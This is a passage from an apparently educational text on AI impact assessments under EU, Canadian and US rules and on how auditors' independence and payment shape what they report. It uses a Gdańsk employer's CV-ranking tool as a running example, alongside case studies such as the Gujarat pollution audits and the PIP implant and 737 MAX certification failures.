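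Follow-up is the easiest step to neglect because the tool is already running and the project team has moved on. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to update an assessment when the use changes materially and to review high-risk uses at least every 12 months. The agency also advises them to watch for vendor changes and suggests that contracts require notice of updates. In the employer's case, someone has to recalculate the ratio with the new applications on 15 July 2027 and be willing to end the trial if the result is bad.

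## Assessments that the law requires of organisations using AI

The employer in Gdańsk was legally free to choose how to test the ranking tool, but it has less freedom in how it handles applicants' personal data. EU data protection law requires an organisation to write an impact assessment before it handles personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, and scoring job applicants almost certainly qualifies. The AI Act requires a further assessment from some deployers. The Canadian and American governments require assessments from their own departments.

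| Assessment | Who must do it? | Who answers for it? | Who sees it? | What if it is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (EU) | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | The data protection authority, on request or if the risk stays high | A fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
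| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU, from December 2027) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems | The deployer | The market surveillance authority receives the results | Penalties under national law |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | The senior official in charge of the programme | The public | Measures by the Treasury Board |
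| AI impact assessment (US) | Federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI | An official who signs to accept the risk | The White House budget office, on request | The agency must stop using the AI |

### Effects and requirements

An impact assessment examines how a particular use could affect people, while a conformity assessment examines whether an object meets stated requirements. The law can require both for the same software.

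If the provider sells its ranking tool to 200 employers, it carries out one conformity assessment, but each employer needs its own impact assessment because their applicants, recruiters and reasons for buying the tool differ. One employer might find little danger because its recruiters read every application. Another might decide against the tool, even if it conforms to the Act, because its recruiters would read only the ten highest-ranked applications.

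The two laws also differ in who decides whether an assessment is needed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Introduction to the Conformity Assessment under the draft EU AI Act*, which predates the final Act, explains that the legislator lists the systems that need a conformity assessment, whether or not they use personal data. Under data protection law, the organisation must first judge whether its use is risky enough to need an assessment.

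An impact assessment can itself be checked for conformity. An inspector could confirm that the employer's document has every part the law requires, even if the document is wrong about who will be harmed.

### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. One of the article's examples is a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that forms the basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them.

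The ranking tool fits this example closely. It evaluates every applicant automatically, and the result influences who gets a job. The wording does not require the decision to be automatic, so the duty still applies if a recruiter makes the final choice. National authorities also publish lists of uses that always need a DPIA. The Future of Privacy Forum, which mentions Poland's list among others, notes that these lists often include profiling and processing that contributes significantly to automated decisions.

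The DPIA has four required parts. For the ranking tool, they could cover the following:

- **Description:** which parts of a CV the tool reads, where the provider stores them and who sees the scores.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** whether the employer could achieve its purpose with less data, for example with a yes/no question about forklift licences.
- **Risks to people:** a strong applicant who loses a job because of a career gap, or a leak of medical details from a covering letter.
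- **Measures:** removing photographs before ranking, reading a random sample of low-ranked applications and setting a date for deletion.

An organisation may abandon a project because it cannot show that the tool is necessary, before anyone has measured the tool's accuracy. For example, if asking applicants about a licence already removes most of the unsuitable ones, an employer will find it harder to justify sending thousands of CVs to another company.

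The employer must complete the DPIA before the processing starts. This applies to its trial on the 400 past applications too, because they contain real people's data. The risk is lower during the six-month background trial because no recruiter sees the rankings, but the tool still profiles real applicants. It would be prudent to write the DPIA before the first trial and revise it using the results.

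The employer is responsible for the DPIA because it decides why and how to use the data. It must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and applicants' views where appropriate. The GDPR does not require a named person to sign the DPIA or the employer to publish it. Where a deployer of a high-risk system must carry out a DPIA, the AI Act requires it to draw on the provider's instructions for use.

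DPIA formats vary between countries. To make DPIAs more consistent, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, has drafted a common template (EDPB, *Enhancing compliance and consistency*, 2026). The board took comments until 9 June 2026. The EDPB says the authorities will then adopt the final version either as their only template or as a model with which national templates must be compatible.

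If the risk remains high after the planned measures, the employer must consult the data protection authority before going ahead, as Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* points out. The authority normally has eight weeks to reply and can extend this by six. It can advise changes or prohibit the processing. The possible delay gives employers a reason to rate the remaining risk as medium rather than high.

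An authority can also object to an inadequate DPIA. In 2023 Britain's data protection regulator provisionally found that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had not adequately assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot, My AI, which it had already launched. Users continued talking to the chatbot while Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, which the regulator accepted in 2024.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

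Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must contain:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the groups of people likely to be affected
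- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account the provider's information
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. For them, it covers all the uses on the Act's high-risk list except critical infrastructure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that other deployers must carry out the assessment only for systems that evaluate creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

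A private company hiring warehouse and office staff must therefore carry out a DPIA but not a fundamental rights assessment. It would have to do both if it provided public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* links such services to tasks in the public interest, in areas such as education, healthcare, social services and housing.

The boundary produces some odd results. Article 27 depends on the kind of organisation deploying the system, so a private hospital would probably have to carry out the assessment even when using AI to rank job applicants for its accounts office. A bank must carry one out for its credit scoring, but normally not for the software that ranks its job applicants, although being refused a job may cause someone a greater loss than being refused a loan.

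The duty to complete a fundamental rights assessment starts on 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for listed high-risk uses, and has the same exemption for older systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). No deployer has yet had to complete one, so nobody can say how good these assessments will be.

Deployers will have to send the results to the market surveillance authority using a template from the EU's AI Office. In similar cases, they may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. If a DPIA already covers some of the required content, the new assessment complements it. A private hospital could therefore write one document about the ranking tool by adding to the DPIA what it lacks, such as how rejected applicants can complain.

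Article 27 is weaker than the GDPR in two ways. First, it does not require a deployer that still finds a high risk to consult the authority and wait for an answer. Second, in the Act as adopted in 2024, the list of fines for deployers covers breaches of their general duties in Article 26 but not breaches of Article 27, so the penalty for not doing an assessment will depend on each country's rules.

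### Canada's assessment as a calculation

Canada's questionnaire scores a project out of 169 risk points and reduces that score by 15% if the department earns at least 62 of the 77 safeguard points. A final score of up to 25% of the 169 points is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Suppose a department wants software to sort applications for a disability benefit. The maximum scores below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, and the department's scores are invented.

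| Risk area | Maximum points | Department's points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 14 |
| System | 17 | 11 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on people | 52 | 34 |
| Data | 55 | 33 |
| Total | 169 | 110 |

The department's 110 points are 65% of the maximum, which puts the project at Level III. If the department earned all 77 safeguard points, the score would fall to 93.5, or 55%, and the project would stay at Level III. To reach Level II, the department would also have to remove 11 risk points, perhaps by using less personal information. The score would then be 0.85 × 99, or about 84 points, which is just under 50%.

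Safeguards can move a project from Level III to Level II only if its risk score starts between about 51% and 59%. They can never lower it by more than one level, and they cannot move a project with the maximum risk score out of Level IV. This prevents a department from making a dangerous project look harmless by writing policies. The weights are more questionable, because a project can score more points for its data than for its impact on people.

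Higher levels require stricter peer review and more human involvement, and at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Some duties apply at every level, including legal consultation, testing, monitoring and a way for people to challenge decisions. The questionnaire records the name of a senior official, the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme. If a department ignores the rules, the Treasury Board can take measures against it under Canada's financial administration law.

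The lowest level has few requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a system for managing a claims workload. The system scored 30 risk points and 29 safeguard points on an older version of the questionnaire, which placed it at Level I, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review or notify the public about the automation. It still had to publish the assessment, and publication can help people whom the score does not protect. An immigration lawyer interviewed for a report described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute uses the published assessments to understand how automated systems influence decisions about his clients.

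### The American rules for high-impact AI

The rules for American federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), directs agencies to adopt AI faster, but also sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. It does not bind private employers or give the public any rights.

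A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil rights, employment or health. OMB presumes that certain uses, including hiring, are high-impact. An agency can conclude that a particular use is not, but an official must give the chief AI officer written reasons.

The agency must test a high-impact system before deploying it. If the agency cannot see the vendor's code, model or data, it must test the system another way, such as by querying it and studying the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The employer in Gdańsk could use either method on the ranking tool.

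The agency must also complete an impact assessment with seven parts:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and whether it suits the purpose
- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- a schedule for reassessment
- the costs and expected savings
- the findings of an independent reviewer
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

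The independent reviewer works for the agency but must not have taken part in developing the system. The person who signs must receive the reviewer's comments before signing. Of the four regimes, this one makes it clearest who is responsible, and a private employer could copy the arrangement at no cost.

Agencies must also monitor the system, train its operators, arrange suitable human oversight, and collect feedback from users and the public where appropriate. People affected by a decision must have access to human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices and had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply.

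A small, temporary pilot is exempt if the chief AI officer has certified it. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. They cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

### What agencies did with the rules

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of these. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Where that information is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency skipped a test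 or ran it without reporting it.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that, by the deadline, Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses of AI and withdrawn four others. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete.

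Other agencies changed how they classified some AI uses. The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 changes by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of these changes may be correct, since the definition also changed between the two years, and eight uses gained the label.

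Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one in use, at the Department of Energy, for the independent review of a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. Waivers may be rare because each one needs the chief AI officer's personal decision and yearly recertification, while classing a tool as not high-impact removes all the safeguards at once and needs only a written explanation.

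The Department of Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department removed the high-impact label from a traveller identity app without stating a reason. The department also deleted the information it had given about the app's safeguards. It relabelled as a pilot a licence plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025.

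The same inventory shows that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had retired a high-impact tool for screening CVs, first deployed in January 2026. The agency had also retired software, in use since 2019, that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond. The new rules may have contributed to these decisions, but the inventory gives no reasons for them.

### When does a ranking decide?

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies they were being too cautious. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, argues that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and the reasoning before adopting the result. OPM extends this view to software that ranks candidates if, among other conditions, an official reviews and certifies the results.

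Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part. He points out that a tool's summaries and recommendations can strongly affect who gets a job and still not be covered by the safeguards (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*).

OPM's own test is stricter than its conclusion suggests. Officials must base each decision on the application itself, and a use counts as high-impact if in practice they merely approve the AI's output. If an agency uses AI to rank 5,000 applications and its officials read only the top 500, nobody reads the other 4,500, and those applicants are rejected on the basis of the ranking. If the officials read all 5,000 at four minutes each, they spend the same 333 hours as before. An agency can therefore rarely have both the exemption and most of the time savings.

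The European Commission's draft guidelines avoid this problem for the ranking tool by classing it as high-risk based on its intended purpose, whoever makes the final choice. The American approach has the advantage of being based on what officials actually do, but it relies on agencies to describe their own practices accurately.

### ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on AI impact assessment published in 2025, offers organisations a voluntary method. It gives guidance on when to carry out an assessment, whom to involve, and how to record the system's intended uses, foreseeable misuse, data, benefits and harms. It also suggests how to combine the assessment with others, such as a DPIA, so that staff do not have to repeat the same answers.

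ISO/IEC 42005 contains guidance, not requirements, so an organisation cannot be certified against it. If the provider of the ranking tool advertised itself as "certified to ISO/IEC 42005", the employer should ask what the certifier had checked. The provider may mean ISO/IEC 42001, which requires impact assessments. Auditors who certify against that standard certify the process, not the conclusions about harms.

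Following ISO/IEC 42005 also does not fulfil a legal duty. The employer could use its headings for the DPIA, but would still have to cover the four parts that Article 35 requires and consult the authority if a high risk remained.

### What auditors and judges found

The closest look at the quality of the American assessments is an audit of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) by the inspector general for tax administration. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that only one of the five cases examined had documents describing how staff had tested the data. Managers said their staff had done the checks but had not made documentation a priority.

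Five cases are too few to estimate a rate for the whole agency, which uses AI in hundreds of ways, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). The checks may have taken place, as the managers say, but nobody can repeat an undocumented check after an update or find out whether it covered the people most likely to suffer from an error. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline.

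If an agency does not classify a use of AI as high-impact, an assessment may never start. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses by April. In September its inspector general said that it needed better classifications for such uses, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). Poor guidance can also weaken an assessment that does take place. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified in government use of AI. GAO recommended adding points specific to AI to agencies' privacy impact assessments, according to ExecutiveGov.

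Courts can go further than auditors and rule on the reasoning in an assessment. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales examined South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The force had written a data protection impact assessment before using the cameras, but the judges found that the force had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights in it, because it overlooked how much discretion officers had over whom to look for and where to place the cameras.

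The court also found that the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, which its equality duty as a public body required it to do. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable, but held that it did not relieve the police of their own duty to check for bias.

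## How independence and payment affect what checkers report

South Wales Police could have hired an outside firm to test its facial recognition software for bias. The judges might have given the firm's report more weight than the manufacturer's assurances. But the report would not necessarily have been more accurate, because a firm can count as an independent third party even when it hopes for another contract from the same client.

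Researchers have tested how much this dependence matters, using factories in India.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases.

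The scheme already had rules to keep auditors honest. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably never took all the samples.

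The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed such an audit around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeats back-checks.
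- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges made surprise visits to some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare reports with independent measurements in both groups.

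Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, compared with 59% in the back-checks. Auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued: auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the dust limit, while back-checks found 14% there.

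About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and they risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

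A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the average. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had a history of violations.

### Which changes made the difference?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because plants under the new system received all three together. Duflo and colleagues think each would have been weak alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business despite the back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the tests, and if nobody checked their work, auditors could keep a higher fee without doing the tests.

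There is better evidence that the auditors responded to incentives. Firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest firms. The accuracy bonus probably also helped, since reported pollution rose sharply when it began. This evidence is weaker because every auditor under the new system became eligible at the same time, and something else could have changed that year.

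The Gujarat experiment shows that an outside audit can be almost useless when the plant picks the auditor, the fee is too low for the work, and nobody repeats the measurements. Gujarat may be an extreme case, because auditors elsewhere often have more of a reputation to lose. Both groups of plants had outside auditors, so the experiment doesn't show whether outsiders are more truthful than insiders.

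Studies of other markets have reached similar conclusions. Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles examined 95 carbon offset projects that, according to earlier research, significantly overstated their climate benefits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) explains that all 95 were on Verra, the largest voluntary registry, which relies on outside auditors. Because the researchers started from known failures, their study cannot measure how often auditors approve bad projects. They attribute the failures to unconscious bias as well as money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). If they are right, a code of ethics will not be enough, because an auditor can favour a client without noticing.

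Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison, because an agency paid by the companies it rates and an agency paid by investors have rated the same companies. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study which found that the two agencies' ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### Breast implants and the announced visit

An outside check can also fail because the checker examines the wrong thing. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system, so the implants carried the CE marking. By the time the French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, about 300,000 women worldwide had received the implants.

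TÜV announced all eight of its visits to PIP's factory between 1998 and 2008, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. TÜV has maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had PIP implants fitted in Germany in 2008 and later removed, sued TÜV. The German courts asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what a notified body had to do under the medical device law of the time. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it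 had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

The court also held that a notified body's role is to protect the people who end up using the device. It left each country to decide whether those people can claim damages from the notified body, as Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) explains. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year.

A French court ordered TÜV to pay millions of euros in 2013, and an appeals court cleared it in 2015. France's highest court then found that TÜV should have investigated further, because TÜV said it had checked PIP's records of raw materials. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019), further investigation might have revealed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021) reported that a Paris appeals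 court found TÜV negligent in 2021, which entitled some 2,700 women to compensation.

Other French appeals courts reached very different decisions that year. In 2024 the highest court again held that the certifier could be liable, because surprise inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, could have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*). In the criminal case against PIP's executives, the courts recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. The two findings are compatible, since PIP deceived TÜV but a more suspicious inspector might still have noticed the fraud.

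PIP's payments to TÜV may not explain the failure, because an inspector paid from a central fund could have made the same announced visits and read the same documents. The EU now requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits of the provider, but does not mention surprise ones.

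Someone auditing the ranking tool could adapt the comparison of gel purchases with sales by counting the versions the provider has released and the bias-test reports it can produce. Fewer reports than versions would reveal skipped tests that checking only a sample of releases might miss.

### The 737 MAX and checkers on the payroll

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, who acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

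The FAA has practical reasons for delegating. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the US Senate that the FAA would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA.

That knowledge did not always reach the FAA. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the crashes described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees doing delegated work perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

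The survey does not prove that pressure changed any particular decision about MCAS, and design errors played a large part in the crashes. Still, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The Boeing employees had the access that outside evaluators are now asking AI companies for, but less freedom to use what they learned, because their careers depended on the company they were checking.

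Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that kept delegation but prohibited managers from interfering with these employees and gave the FAA a role in appointing them. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. If Boeing's inspectors find far fewer faults than the FAA's, the FAA will have a reason to investigate.

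### New York's bias audits

New York City regulates software similar to the ranking tool. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, though either company may pay for the audit.

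The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, using the same ratio of selection rates as the employer in Gdańsk, which New York City calls an "impact ratio". For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer in New York could publish a ratio of 0.70, like the one for women in the Gdańsk trial, and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination would still apply. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

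*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%). These figures do not show how many employers broke New York City's AI hiring law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion.

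An employer can decide that its recruiters give the tool too little weight for the law to cover it, and it does not have to publish its reasoning. An outsider who finds no audit on the employer's website cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that the law does not cover, or is breaking the law. An employer that expects bad figures also has a reason to conclude that its tool is not covered, so the published audits may give too favourable a picture. Those audits are also hard to study. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) found 116 public audits between July 2023 and early November 2024, but had extensive trouble locating them and extracting the data.

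The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement ineffective. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also called the city's helpline to ask about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

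The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Stronger enforcement could produce more audits, but outsiders will still struggle to judge compliance unless employers must also publish why they decided a tool is not covered.

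### Remedies and what they cost

Accreditation can establish that an auditor is competent, but the auditor still depends on its client for income. The remedies below address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A company cannot shop for a lenient auditor | A new auditor has to learn the company's systems, and may lack the right expertise |
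| Pooled fees | The auditor's pay does not depend on pleasing one client | Someone must collect the money and set a fee that covers the work |
| Back-checks | An auditor who invents results risks exposure | Some work is done twice, and the second checker needs the same access |
| Liability | A careless auditor may have to pay the people harmed | Cases take years, and auditors may raise fees or narrow their reports |
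| Public reports | Outsiders can find errors and compare auditors | Companies may withhold confidential material or avoid audits |
| Oversight of auditors | A public body can remove a bad auditor | The overseer needs expert staff and the will to act |

Back-checks are effective even when they cover a minority of audits. If each plant has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents readings at ten plants has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of avoiding any back-check. Back-checks should be easier for software than for plant emissions, because a second tester can run the same version on the same applications, while emissions change from day to day. However, the provider would have to keep that version, and a tool built on a language model may give slightly different answers each time.

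Gujarat's reform nearly doubled the price of an audit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the full cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions. They also warn that auditors and back-checkers might collude if the system ran for longer. For complex businesses, they suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year, so that auditors don't have to learn a new client's books every year.

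India has since written random assignment of auditors into its national rules for environmental audits. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* lists enforcement, funding, and auditors' capacity and independence among the challenges the new system still faces.

Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but it can work slowly. In the PIP litigation, France's highest court was still ruling on TÜV's liability 14 years after the fraud was discovered. *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, points out that notified bodies may owe damages to distributors as well as patients, and that a manufacturer's fraud may not be a defence. A small firm that audits AI systems might be unable to insure itself against claims on that scale.

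For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the United States created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. That reform left companies paying their own auditors, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay AI auditors.

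Buyers could pay instead. If 200 employers considering the ranking tool contributed €500 each, they would have €100,000 to spend on an auditor of their choice. The provider would have to cooperate. Employers that contributed nothing could still read a published report, so each would be tempted to let the others pay. A trade association could solve this by including the cost in its membership fee.

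An employer acting alone can ask the provider whether anyone repeated the tests, who chose the auditor, and whether the provider could have stopped the report. It can also obtain some of the auditor's test applications and run them through the tool again as a small back-check.

### The case for self-assessment

Like a frontier developer reviewing its own model, the provider of the ranking tool can work faster and with more access than an outside auditor. It could run its bias tests overnight on each monthly version and delay the release of any version that failed, while an outside audit can take months.

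The deploying organisation has its own advantage, because its staff know the setting. A recruiter in Gdańsk may recognise that the tool is marking down people who worked for a local employer that closed, where an auditor from another country would see an ordinary career gap.

Readers of a self-assessment can also see the provider's name on the declaration and allow for the provider's interest, whereas they may stop asking questions when they see an outside body's mark. PIP's patients had good reason to think somebody had checked what was in the implants. In Gujarat, the regulator at least knew the audits were unreliable, but a neighbour reading one might not have.

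How much to trust a self-assessment depends partly on who a mistake would harm. An outside check would add the most where a hiring tool ranks strong applicants too low, because that error does the employer little harm and is hard to notice.

Insiders and outsiders can also share the testing. The provider could test all 12 of a year's releases itself, while an outside laboratory repeated three of the tests without announcing which. If the provider had falsified four of the results, the laboratory would have about a 75% chance of repeating at least one of the falsified tests, for roughly a quarter of the cost of testing every release.

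## Whether a result holds for another use, place or version

Even if an honest outside laboratory repeated the provider's tests on every release of the ranking tool, it would be using its own test applications, perhaps in English and for office jobs. The employer in Gdańsk also hires warehouse staff who apply in Polish. Before relying on someone else's result, the employer needs reasons to expect a similar result with its own vacancies.

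### Four tests for a borrowed result

The employer can put any such result through four tests:

- The checker examined the same system in the same configuration.
- The check covered the same intended purpose.
- The people and conditions were similar.
- The requirement bears on what the employer wants to know.

Two systems with the same version number can be configured differently. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists four layers where changes occur: the model, the system around it (such as its standing instructions and connected tools), the safeguards, and the arrangements for human oversight. If the employer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings menu, it is using a different configuration from the one the provider tested, even though the code has not changed.

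The purpose tested can differ from the actual purpose in equally small ways. A provider may have tested whether the tool ranks strong applicants in the top 30, whom recruiters consider first. That test gives little support for automatically rejecting the bottom half, because it did not examine how the tool orders people in the middle of the list.

A tool that behaves identically can still give different results under different conditions. Suppose it shortlists 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones. At an employer where half of all applicants are qualified, 89% of the shortlist is qualified (0.40 / 0.45). At a second employer, where only 5% are qualified, the figure falls to 30% (0.04 / 0.135). The 89% could truthfully appear in a brochure, yet most of the second employer's shortlist would be unqualified.

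The requirement matters because a good score may not measure what the organisation needs to know. A recruitment tool that agrees with recruiters' past decisions 90% of the time may save them work, but the figure is poor evidence that the tool is fair to women, since a tool can reach it by copying the recruiters' bias.

A result that fails one test of whether it applies elsewhere can still be useful. If only the language differs, an employer can test the system on some Polish job applications and need not repeat the rest of the assessment.

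### The Epic sepsis model

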